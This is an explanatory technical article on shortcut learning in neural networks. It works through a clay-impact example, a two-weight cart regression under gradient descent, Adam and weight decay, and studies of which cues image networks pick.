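# Shortcut learning in neural networks: why training on narrow data discards physical quantities the fit does not need

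## What a shortcut is, and what makes a physical quantity unneeded

Neural networks, the computer models behind most current AI, learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Shortcut learning is a common failure in which the learned rule fits the examples, often very accurately, but depends on something that merely accompanied the right answer in them, so it fails when conditions change. In networks that learn about physical systems, the rule may use an object's size, colour or outline and leave out the velocity, force or energy that governs what happens.

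Suppose a laboratory drops steel balls into soft clay and films them. A network receives the film up to the moment of impact and has to predict the volume of the dent, which is roughly proportional to the ball's kinetic energy, ½mv². The laboratory has two balls and always drops the 1 kg ball from half a metre, so it lands with about 4.9 joules, and the 2 kg ball from one metre, so it lands with about 19.6 joules. The network can fit all these films by telling the large ball from the small one, without estimating speed. If the laboratory then swaps the heights, each ball lands with 9.8 joules and makes the same dent, but a network that relies on size still predicts a dent four times as large for the heavier ball.

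### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it as a single name for failures in image recognition, language processing and game playing. In the paper's simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other places.

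The training distribution is the range and mix of situations that supply the training examples. Developers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection, and all three rules score equally well on those. Only a test out of distribution, on situations outside that range or mix, can separate them. The intended solution is the rule the designers wanted the network to learn, which uses shape for the stars and moons and kinetic energy for the clay. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that the intended rule would handle correctly. A network trained only on clay will predict badly for concrete, but so would a correct rule about clay, so that failure doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut.

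Researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as reliance on factors in a scene that do not cause the correct action. In one of the paper's examples, a robot had seen one instruction only from camera position A and another only from camera position B. When given the second instruction from position A, it carried out the first. This definition suits the camera position, which has no bearing on the task. It fits the clay less well, because a ball's size does affect the dent through its mass, and the mistake is using size alone. The broader definition, which identifies a shortcut by its failure under changed conditions, covers both cases.

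### The condition for an unneeded quantity

A static cue S is a property that stays fixed during an episode and can be read from a single moment, such as size or colour. A dynamic variable D describes motion or change, and reading it usually requires comparing two or more moments. In the clay example, S is the ball's size, D is its speed at impact, and the target Y is the volume of the dent.

Networks that predict numbers commonly minimise the squared error, the average of (Y − prediction)² over the training examples. The best possible prediction from S alone is E[Y | S], the average of Y over all training situations that share that value of S. With both quantities at hand, the best prediction is E[Y | S, D]. Access to D therefore lowers the smallest achievable error by

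E[ ( E[Y | S, D] − E[Y | S] )² ].

This gain is zero exactly when

E[Y | S, D] = E[Y | S]

for practically every combination of S and D that occurs in the training distribution. D is then an unneeded quantity: once the network has the cue, D cannot improve its predictions there.

D can be unneeded even if it causes Y. In the clay experiment, speed always affects the dent, and it is unneeded only because the laboratory paired each height with one ball. Whether a quantity is needed also depends on the target. Speed would be needed to predict the ball's position in the next frame, for example. A quantity can also be nearly unneeded. Suppose the technician's drop height varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Speed then carries some information that size lacks, but that information accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variance in impact energy, so a network that uses size alone would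 gain almost nothing by also using speed.

The condition can also hold in both directions. With two balls and two heights, size and speed each determine the other, so a network that computed the speed would not need the size. A rule based on speed alone would fit the films equally well and would also fail after the swap. The equation describes only the data, so it does not determine which of the rules that fit the data a network will learn.

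### What chooses among rules that fit equally well

A neural network consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Training begins with random weights. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, which shrinks any weight that isn't needed to keep the error low.

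When many rules fit about equally well, this procedure still returns only one of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the choice depends on the architecture, the training data, the error measure and the optimiser (the particular variant of gradient descent). The architecture can make a shortcut impossible to learn. The star-and-moon network could learn about position because it connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the picture, could not have learned that shortcut.

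The optimiser can change what a network learns even when the architecture stays the same. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) compared networks that forecast financial series and found that those trained with different optimisers had nearly equal errors but responded in markedly different ways to the same input. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that developers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it tends to produce, much as they choose an architecture.

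A network can train on data that contains a misleading correlation without learning a shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows this for a classifier with two inputs, one reliable and one that merely correlates with the label in training. Because of the correlation, the classifier tends to give the unreliable input some positive weight. But the reliable input can still dominate the decision, in which case the classifier makes no mistakes even where the correlation reverses. If the unreliable input dominates, the classifier may do well on one new dataset and fail on another. Showing that a network learned a shortcut therefore requires evidence about the rule it learned, not just a correlation in its training data.

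### An older version of the problem: persistent excitation

Control engineers faced this problem long before deep learning. An adaptive controller estimates the parameters of a plant, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, from measured inputs and outputs while it runs. It may learn less about them as its control improves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) notes that a controller tends to hold the plant at a set point or on a fixed path, and that the resulting data may not be rich enough to single out one model.

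The requirement that the data be rich enough goes by the name of persistent excitation, which Padoan, Scarciotti and Astolfi, in *A geometric characterisation of persistently exciting signals generated by autonomous systems*, trace to a 1965 paper by Åström and Bohlin. In its standard form, a signal ω(t) with several components is persistently exciting if there is some window length T for which the matrix

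∫ ω(τ) ω(τ)ᵀ dτ, taken from t to t + T,

is positive definite for every t. In plain terms, within every window the signal has some component along every direction, and no combination of its components stays at zero throughout. For linear systems the lecture notes give a simple count. An input that contains n different frequencies is persistently exciting of order n, and the order must be at least the number of parameters to estimate. A constant input contains a single frequency, zero, and so can settle only one parameter.

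Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, connect the idea to gradient descent. For a linear model with weights θ, inputs xᵢ, targets yᵢ and step size δ, each update is

θ ← θ − δ Σ xᵢ (xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ).

Every correction is a sum of multiples of the inputs. If the inputs span the whole space, there is one best θ, and small enough steps reach it. If they do not, no correction points in the missing directions. The weights keep their initial values in those directions, even if the error falls to zero, so the initial weights influence which rule the network learns. The clay films lack balls of the same size that arrive at clearly different speeds.

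In flight control, too, a system can perform well with incorrect parameters. In the adaptive controllers described by *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the aircraft can follow its commanded path without error while the controller's weights remain wrong. Engineers usually address this by deliberately pushing the system away from equilibrium in its first moments. This excitation need not be equally strong in all directions. In *On the Fundamental Limit of the Stochastic Gradient Identification Algorithm*, Yao and Zhang (2025) studied a method that updates its estimate after each new measurement. They proved that it still finds the true parameters if the imbalance between the most and least excited directions grows more slowly than roughly the logarithm of the accumulated squared input.

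The parallel has limits. An engineer may need the true parameters, but very different weights are harmless in a neural network if they compute the same function. The conditions on the data are also harder to meet for a neural network. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) shows that inputs rich enough to determine the parameters of a linear physical model can be insufficient when a neural network runs in parallel with it and both contribute to the prediction. Later layers of a network also receive only what earlier layers pass on. Nar and Sastry show that these signals tend to lose dimensions during training, so a large and varied data set does not by itself keep every layer excited.

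### Never computed, unused or erased

A network that predicts the wrong dent after the heights change has failed to use speed correctly. Three different things could have happened to the information about speed inside the network, and the wrong prediction alone doesn't show which. People often confuse these possibilities, but each requires different evidence.

| Outcome | What probes find | What interventions find |
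|---|---|---|
| Never computed | No readable value beyond what an untrained network offers, in any layer or at any stage of training | No internal value to alter |
| Decodable but unused | A readable value in the trained network | Altering the value leaves the output as it was |
| Erased | A readable value earlier in training or in an earlier layer, and none later | An effect at most where the value is still readable |

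A linear probe is the standard tool for testing whether a quantity can be decoded from a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations a for many inputs, and fits a readout wᵀa + b to a quantity such as speed. If the readout predicts speed well on new inputs, speed is decodable at that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed probe does not show the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear readout cannot extract.

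A successful readout also does not show that training produced the value. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. A linear readout from the last convolutional layer of an image network with random weights identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent by chance. After they trained networks to recognise one letter, the other was less decodable than in the untrained network but still above chance. Without the untrained baseline, the remaining decodability would have looked like a result of training.

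Being able to decode a value also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. For example, a network might encode a pendulum's energy but predict the next swing without it. To test whether the network uses a value, a researcher has to change the value and observe the output. In an interchange intervention on the clay network, the researcher would run the network on a slow ball and a fast ball of the same size, then copy only the component of the activations that represents speed from the fast run into the slow run. If the network uses speed, the predicted dent should grow by the amount the physics requires.

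If changing the activations along a probe's direction doesn't affect the output, the probe may be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why in *Pretty Linear Liars*. An ordinary least-squares probe weights each principal direction of the activations (the independent directions along which they vary) by its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight from a tiny, accidental covariance, even though the network never uses it. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model known to use an internal direction for people's birth years. Copying one person's value into another along the ordinary probe's direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Using a probe with a penalty on its weights cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a method that searches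 directly for directions that change the output. A null result from an unpenalised probe is thus weak evidence that the network doesn't use a quantity.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where it is made. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision network that counts objects. In the middle layers, altering the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though the count was only weakly decodable from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to decode at the same positions, but altering the activations there no longer affected the answer.

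Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that compresses 16 features into four internal numbers and then reconstructs them. After training it to keep one feature out of its output, they continued training only the other 15 outputs, without weight decay. The unwanted feature's internal contribution shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they held that feature at zero in the inputs, its weights did not change. Interference explains the shrinkage. A feature that shares space with others disturbs their reconstruction, so gradient descent shrinks it to lower the error. Training can therefore remove a quantity that the objective does not require, even without a penalty on the weights.

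A finding that a feature has been erased holds only for the kinds of probe that researchers have tried. In one case, a linear probe's score fell from 0.87 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.72. The second probe stopped detecting the feature only when the researchers added noise to the activations.

Retraining part of a network is another way to tell whether it has lost useful features or is just not using them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, joined earlier layers trained on images containing a misleading cue, such as a watermark, to later layers trained on clean images. If the later layers can restore the accuracy, the earlier layers still had the useful features and the original network was not using them. If not, the earlier layers have lost those features, at least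 in any form the later layers can learn to use. Across several image networks, shallow layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and deeper layers mostly by losing the features that would have worked without it.

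## A cart's speed and size: the effect worked out in a two-weight model

A linear model with two weights is simple enough to solve by hand, and training can already remove a correct physical law from it. Suppose a laboratory launches carts along a level, frictionless track and records how many metres each one travels in one second. That distance equals the cart's speed v. The model receives the speed and the cart's measured size s, and predicts

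distance = w₁s + w₂v.

The true law has weights (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1). The laboratory has subtracted the average from each quantity, so v = 1 means one metre per second faster than average and s = 0 means average size. Speed has variance 1. For the training data, the laboratory launched larger carts faster, so that s = 3v exactly.

On these carts the prediction is (3w₁ + w₂)v, and every pair of weights with

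3w₁ + w₂ = 1

fits perfectly. The pairs form a straight line that contains the true law, the rule (1/3, 0), which uses size alone, and every mixture of the two.

### Where gradient descent and Adam stop

The objective is half the mean squared error, which here is ½(3w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its gradient is (3w₁ + w₂ − 1) times (3, 1), so each step changes the weight on size three times as much as the weight on speed. Starting with both weights at zero, gradient descent moves along the direction (3, 1) and reaches the line of perfect fits at (0.3, 0.1). For a cart of average size with v = 1, the trained model predicts 0.1, while the true answer is 1.

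Among all perfect fits, (0.3, 0.1) has the smallest sum of squared weights, so it is the minimum-norm solution. Linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero always ends at this solution, because the steps stay within the directions that the inputs span. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, point out that small batches and momentum (a running average of past steps) don't change this result.

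Every other perfect fit consists of the minimum-norm solution plus something that the data cannot detect, as *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) notes. For the cart this gives

(w₁, w₂) = (0.3, 0.1) + c·(−1, 3).

The true law has c = 0.3 and the size-only rule has c = −1/30. Training from zero leaves c at zero.

The rule (0.3, 0.1) makes an error of 0.3(s − 3v), which is proportional to the gap between a cart's size and the usual size for its speed. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gradual failure in deep networks. They trained one network to estimate the rotation of a handwritten "2" and another to name digits. In both tasks, the background colour usually went with a certain range of angles or digits. On unusual combinations, the digit classifier mostly either succeeded or failed outright, whereas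 the angle estimates grew steadily worse as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. In the cart problem this division cancels the factor of three between the two weights' gradients, if one ignores the tiny constant that Adam adds for numerical stability. Both weights therefore grow equally and stop at 0.25, which raises the prediction for the fast cart of average size from 0.1 to 0.25. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that in classification, Adam's tendency toward equal weights can disappear when it processes one example at a time. In the cart problem the tendency remains, because every cart produces gradients in the ratio three to one.

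Equal weights help only when the reliable input has the smaller gradient. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which the reliable input had the largest gradient. Gradient descent classified new examples correctly, but Adam gave two uninformative constant inputs as much weight as the reliable one, and together they outweighed it. In the cart problem, speed has the smaller gradient, so Adam does better. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for Adam in two-layer networks. On the paper's synthetic data, gradient descent relied on one of two informative inputs, while Adam used both. Adam also did better on six benchmarks with misleading cues.

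### Weight decay removes the true law

Now start the model at the true law. The error is zero, so the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent leaves the weights where they are. Weight decay of strength L adds ½L(w₁² + w₂²) to the objective. With small steps, and with time t defined as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the weights follow

dw/dt = −(3w₁ + w₂ − 1)·(3, 1) − L·w.

To solve this, split the true law into (0.3, 0.1) + (−0.3, 0.9). The data hold the first part in place: if it shrinks, the error rises, and the gradient restores it at a rate of 3² + 1² = 10. The second part contributes 3 × (−0.3) + 0.9 = 0 to every training prediction. Nothing opposes its decay, so

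w(t) ≈ (0.3, 0.1) + exp(−L·t)·(−0.3, 0.9).

The formula is approximate only because decay also shrinks the first part slightly, by 0.1 per cent when L = 0.01. At that decay strength, the second part has a half-life of about 69 time units (ln 2/0.01), or about 6,900 steps of size 0.01. The weight on speed falls from 1 to 0.55 after one half-life, to 0.19 after 230 time units, and finally to 0.1. The mean squared error on the training carts stays below about one millionth throughout.

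Training partly erases a correct solution. The model still receives the speed but loses nine-tenths of its response to it. A probe fitted to the training carts would not detect the change, because the model's output on those carts equals their speed almost exactly throughout training. Only a cart whose size and speed do not match would reveal it.

The same two stages appear in much more general models. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, training with very weak decay first follows the same path as training without decay. Then, at times of order 1/L, it drifts along the set of solutions it has reached, reducing the size of the weights. They propose this drift as an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later.

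The drift can also lead to the right answer. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained a two-weight model on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, with starting weights (−1, 1). The model quickly reached (0, 2), which fits the example but gives the wrong sum for most other pairs of numbers. Decay then moved it to (1, 1), the correct rule for addition. The mechanism is the same as with the cart, but the outcome differs because the smallest weights that fit Musat's example happen to be the true rule. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns only the path of the weights and does not by itself imply better predictions on new data.

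### What a few exceptional carts change

Suppose that for a share e of the carts the laboratory chooses size independently of speed, keeping both variances the same. The covariance between size and speed falls from 3 to 3(1 − e), and the best weights under decay become

w₁ = 3(1 − e)L / D

w₂ = (9 + L − 9(1 − e)²) / D,

where D = (9 + L)(1 + L) − 9(1 − e)².

Without decay, L = 0 and the solution is exactly (0, 1) for any e above zero, because even a single exception makes the true law the only perfect fit. With decay, the solution depends on the number of exceptions.

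We can compare the resulting rules by their error on carts whose size is always independent of speed. The mean squared error on these carts is 9w₁² + (1 − w₂)². The first term is the variation that size causes in the predictions, and the second comes from too weak a response to speed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives this split for squared error in general, so removing a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue always lowers its error on such a test.

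| Training | Weight on size | Weight on speed | Error when size is independent of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, no exceptions | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.62 |
| Adam from zero, no exceptions | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.13 |
| Decay L = 0.01, 1% exceptions | 0.106 | 0.677 | 0.21 |
| Decay L = 0.01, 10% exceptions | 0.015 | 0.950 | 0.004 |
| Always predicting the average distance | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

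When the training data contain no exceptional carts, both optimisers arrive at rules that do worse on this test than a rule that ignores the cart. Making one per cent of the carts exceptions removes most of this error. The remaining fault is hard to see in training because the average error there is only 0.2 per cent of the variance in distance, although it is 21 per cent on the exceptional carts.

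The speed of learning explains these figures. At e = 1% and without decay, gradient descent corrects the combination of weights that most carts determine at a rate of 9.98. It corrects the other combination, which only the exceptions determine, at a rate of 0.0179, about 556 times slower. A model that starts from zero quickly gets close to (0.3, 0.1) and then needs about 39 time units to halve the remaining distance to the true law. If training stops early, the model keeps much of the shortcut even though the data contain enough information to remove it.

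Weight decay opposes this slow correction. At L = 0.01, it pulls the slowly learned combination towards zero at a rate of 0.01, while the data pull it towards its true value at 0.0179. Training therefore recovers 0.0179/(0.0179 + 0.01), or 64 per cent, of what was missing from the minimum-norm solution, giving a weight on speed of about 0.68. For small e, the data's rate is roughly 1.8e, so it matches the decay rate of 0.01 when about 0.56 per cent of carts are exceptions. With ten times stronger decay, the same effect would require about ten times as many exceptions.

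*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends this analysis to models with many inputs and to finite, noisy samples. Bombari and Mondelli separate each input into a core part, which determines the target, and a spurious part, which only correlates with it. In a photograph of a boat, these could be the boat and the blue background. To measure the model's reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and calculate the covariance between the model's new output and the original label. For the cart, this measure is 3(1 − e)w₁, or 0.32 at 1 per cent exceptions and 0.04 at 10 per cent.

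They proved that linear regression without a penalty learns no such reliance on average, provided the data vary in every direction. Adding a penalty creates this reliance, and a very strong penalty removes it again, but only by shrinking all of the model's output. In the cart model with 1 per cent exceptions, the weight on size peaks at 0.27 when L is about 0.42.

Their result about choosing the penalty matters more in practice. When the targets contain noise, some penalty improves predictions on new data from the training distribution. If there are enough examples and the components of the core part are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty makes the model rely on the spurious part, and a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. A developer who tunes weight decay on ordinary held-out data will therefore tend to select a model that partly relies on the shortcut.

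Experiments on image classifiers give some support for the effect of exceptions. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to photographs from ten classes, one colour for each class. A network trained only on photographs with matching borders scored 10.2 per cent on photographs without borders, about the same as guessing. The score rose to 58.5 per cent when the matching colour appeared with probability 0.95 in training, and to 78.2 per cent when the probability was 0.5.

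Truong and Truong also argue that weight decay helps networks abandon shortcuts, because shortcuts need larger weights than the intended solution. The cart is a counterexample, since its true law has the larger weights. Their own evidence is also weak. At a matching probability of 0.95, accuracy without borders was 58 to 69 per cent under the weakest decay and 55 to 58 per cent under moderate decay. The paper is also inconsistent about which kind of solution has the smaller weights.

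### The result depends on scale

Size gets most of the weight because its values are three times as large as those of speed, not because size is static and speed is dynamic. If we record speed in decimetres per second, the model receives u = 10v and the perfect fits satisfy 3w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero then reaches (3, 10)/109, or about (0.028, 0.092), so speed now gets most of the weight. For the fast cart of average size, u = 10 and the prediction is 0.92 instead of 0.1.

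With the change of units, weight decay also favours speed over size. The true law is now (0, 0.1), and decay removes only about 8 per cent of its response to speed. If the model instead starts from the size-only rule, decay turns it into a rule that depends mostly on speed.

More generally, if the speed input is kv, gradient descent from zero gives speed a share k²/(k² + 9) of the total response. With Adam the share is k/(k + 3), which depends less on scale. When k = 3, the inputs have equal variance and both optimisers split the response equally between them. Rescaling inputs to equal variance, a common step before training, would therefore remove the bias towards size, but the learned rule would still be half wrong.

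For a later layer in a deep network, a quantity's scale depends on how strongly the incoming activations vary with it, not only on its units. Bombari and Mondelli tested the role of variance on photographs of boats and trucks. Before training, they partly evened out the background's variance across directions, while correcting for its overall size. The less this variance was concentrated in a few directions, the less the models relied on the background. In video, a static cue may often have the advantage, because an object's colour affects many pixels in every frame while a small movement changes only a few, but this has to be measured in each case.

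### Depth, nonlinearity and noise

The cart model has one layer, is linear and receives exact measurements. Adding depth can make the shortcut stronger. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a product of several trainable numbers, so w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂ in the two-layer case. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so weights grow faster as they get larger. If all four factors start at one thousandth, the multiple by which the weight on speed grows is only the cube root of the multiple for size. When the weight on size reaches about 1/3 and the error vanishes, the weight on speed is about 0.00007.

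This is an example of a general result that, from very small starting values, such networks reach the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which for the cart is (1/3, 0). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to deeper networks in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*. In those networks, each absolute weight in the sum is multiplied by its own factor, which depends on the proportions of the starting values. For the cart, the network would use speed only if the factor for size were more than three times the factor for speed.

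Decay is also more destructive in the factored model. At the true law, a penalty on the factors leaves a small error of magnitude L. That error pushes the two factors of the size weight up at a rate of 3L, while decay shrinks them at a rate of L. Any trace of size therefore grows until it replaces speed completely. Deep regression networks lose information in a related way, since their last layers keep only as many directions of variation as the target has.

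The cart model also receives speed as an input, whereas a network given film has to compute it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer classifier that likewise has to compute the feature it needs. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third input matches the label in all but a small share of examples. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce little gradient, so it hardly learns the correct rule.

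LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number of inputs grows and the share of exceptions shrinks fast enough, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the correct rule if the cue were absent. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule while retaining the cue.

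Nonlinearity can also act like a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli analysed very wide networks that keep their random first-layer weights and train only the output layer. These networks predict almost exactly like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer sets the penalty to zero. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function. In one comparison, it was about 0.05 with the common function tanh, and reliance on the spurious part remained. With a function closer to a straight line, the penalty was about 0.005 and that reliance almost disappeared. Ordinary two-layer networks, with both layers trained, also clearly relied on spurious cues in images, even when trained with almost no weight decay.

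Noise in the measured distances makes decay harder to avoid. With 1,000 carts, 1 per cent exceptions and a measurement error of half a metre, the estimate of the slowly learned combination has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.005 for the other combination. A penalty reduces that uncertainty, but does so by shrinking the direction that distinguishes speed from size. This kind of shrinkage was useful in the probes that Emneby and colleagues studied because the low-variance directions carried accidental correlations, whereas the cart's low-variance direction carries the physical law. Letting a network adjust its features does not necessarily fix this. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses penalised regression after one step of feature learning and finds that the step mainly reverses the shrinkage in high-variance directions.

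Noise in the speed reading creates a shortcut even without weight decay. Suppose the laboratory measures size exactly but speed with an error of 0.1 metres per second. If every cart follows s = 3v, the best possible rule on the training distribution is (1/3, 0), because speed can be calculated from size more accurately than the speedometer measures it. With 1 per cent exceptions, the best rule is (0.110, 0.666), almost the same as with exact measurements and decay of L = 0.01. Changing the optimiser or turning off weight decay would not help here, because the shortcut lowers the training error.

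## Images with two equally good cues: which one a network picks

In the cart model, the scales of the two inputs determine how gradient descent divides the response between them. An image network receives only pixels and has to compute colour, size or shape from them, so it is harder to predict which cue the network will use. Researchers have studied this by training networks on pictures in which two or more cues predict the label equally well, then testing them on pictures in which the cues disagree.

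### A digit above a photograph

Researchers have often cited simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, as a reason neural networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also lead a network to leave good information unused.

Each example in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label. For the first number, the two classes lie on either side of zero, so one threshold separates them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues call a cue simpler if the best decision boundary based on it has fewer linear pieces, so the first number, with one piece, is a simpler cue than any of the others, with four.

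One image dataset combines two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Each image has a digit above a photograph. Every image in one class shows a zero above a car, and every image in the other shows a one above a truck.

To find out which half a network used, they randomised one half at a time. They replaced each digit with one drawn at random from the whole collection, so that only the photograph was informative, and then did the same with the photographs. All four image networks they tested relied on the digit alone. Their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were random, but even the size of their outputs was essentially unchanged when the photographs were random. One of the networks told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs without the digits, so the photographs were usable.

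That figure also means that the two halves were not quite equally good cues in practice, since the digits allowed 100 per cent accuracy. The synthetic data do not have this problem, because networks reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex cues when the simple one was absent. When the simple cue was present, they used only that one, even alongside 249 complex cues.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when it predicts the label less accurately than the others. In another version, the first number predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while the other cues, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the first number and scored about 95 per cent on new data. A search over step sizes, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Their training accuracy was above 98 per cent, more than the first number alone allows,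 so they must have fitted some of the remaining training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) considers data in which one input separates the classes with a single threshold and any number of others separate them only with a nonlinear boundary. The paper proves that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence, depends only on the single-threshold input, assuming that the inputs are independent of one another within each class and that certain technical conditions hold.

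### Colour, size, shape and orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared four cues at once using pictures of simple geometric figures. In the training pictures, colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted perfectly which of three classes a picture belonged to. For example, one class might contain only small red squares within one range of angles. The test pictures included every combination of the cues. If a network uses only colour, its predicted class will match the colour in every test picture and each of the other cues in a third of them.

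A fully connected network and a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, used colour almost exclusively. A convolutional network relied mainly on colour and less on size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten runs with different initial weights. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the class, size took its place. All four cues are static, so a network can strongly prefer one cue even when none requires comparing two moments.

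Scimeca and colleagues then measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest convolutional network that could learn it with a training error below 1 per cent. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest number they tried. The networks preferred the cues in the same order.

Their explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To test this, they took networks that already used a particular cue, shifted the weights at random and resumed training on the pictures in which all cues agreed. Networks that used colour kept using it even after large shifts, while the others increasingly switched to colour. By this measure, however, solutions based on shape were more stable than those based on size, even though networks preferred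 size to shape. The explanation therefore accounts for the cues ranked first and last, but not for the order of those in between.

The evidence from photographs of faces is weaker. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on pictures like those in training, so the networks probably also used a cue that the researchers had not labelled. Scimeca and colleagues did not report how complex these cues were.

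Hermann and Lampinen found a related ranking using images in which two cues each predicted the label. Networks relied on colour more than shape, and on shape more than texture. This ranking matched how well a linear readout could recover each cue from the network before training.

They also tested whether a more reliable cue could overcome this advantage. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. Half the digits carried an easy cue that a linear readout could extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that depended on a nonlinear combination of digits. In every test, the hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was nearly useless, but had already switched to the easy cue when its accuracy reached 80 per cent.

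### What happens to the cue that loses

In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, the cue the network did not pick usually remained partly decodable. But when colour and shape each fully determined the label, shape was less decodable in some layers after training than before.

In the binary data, by contrast, a readout could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear readouts did little better. The individual digits that made up the cue were still about 80 per cent decodable even when they had no bearing on the label, so the network had kept much of the information about the digits without computing their combination. Speed in a film could be lost in the same way, because a network may represent an object's position in each frame without computing the difference between positions, although a difference is easier to learn than the combination in this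 experiment.

Changing the training procedure can lead a network to learn the cue it would otherwise neglect. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the pictures of digits and photographs over successive rounds. He used a modified gradient descent based on how the main directions of variation in the weight matrices develop during training. Probes of the middle layers recovered the content of the photographs much better in networks from late rounds than in early ones.

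### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one cue, it may receive too little training signal to learn another, as happened in LaBonte and Muthukumar's classifier. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in a study of features that occur with different frequencies. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

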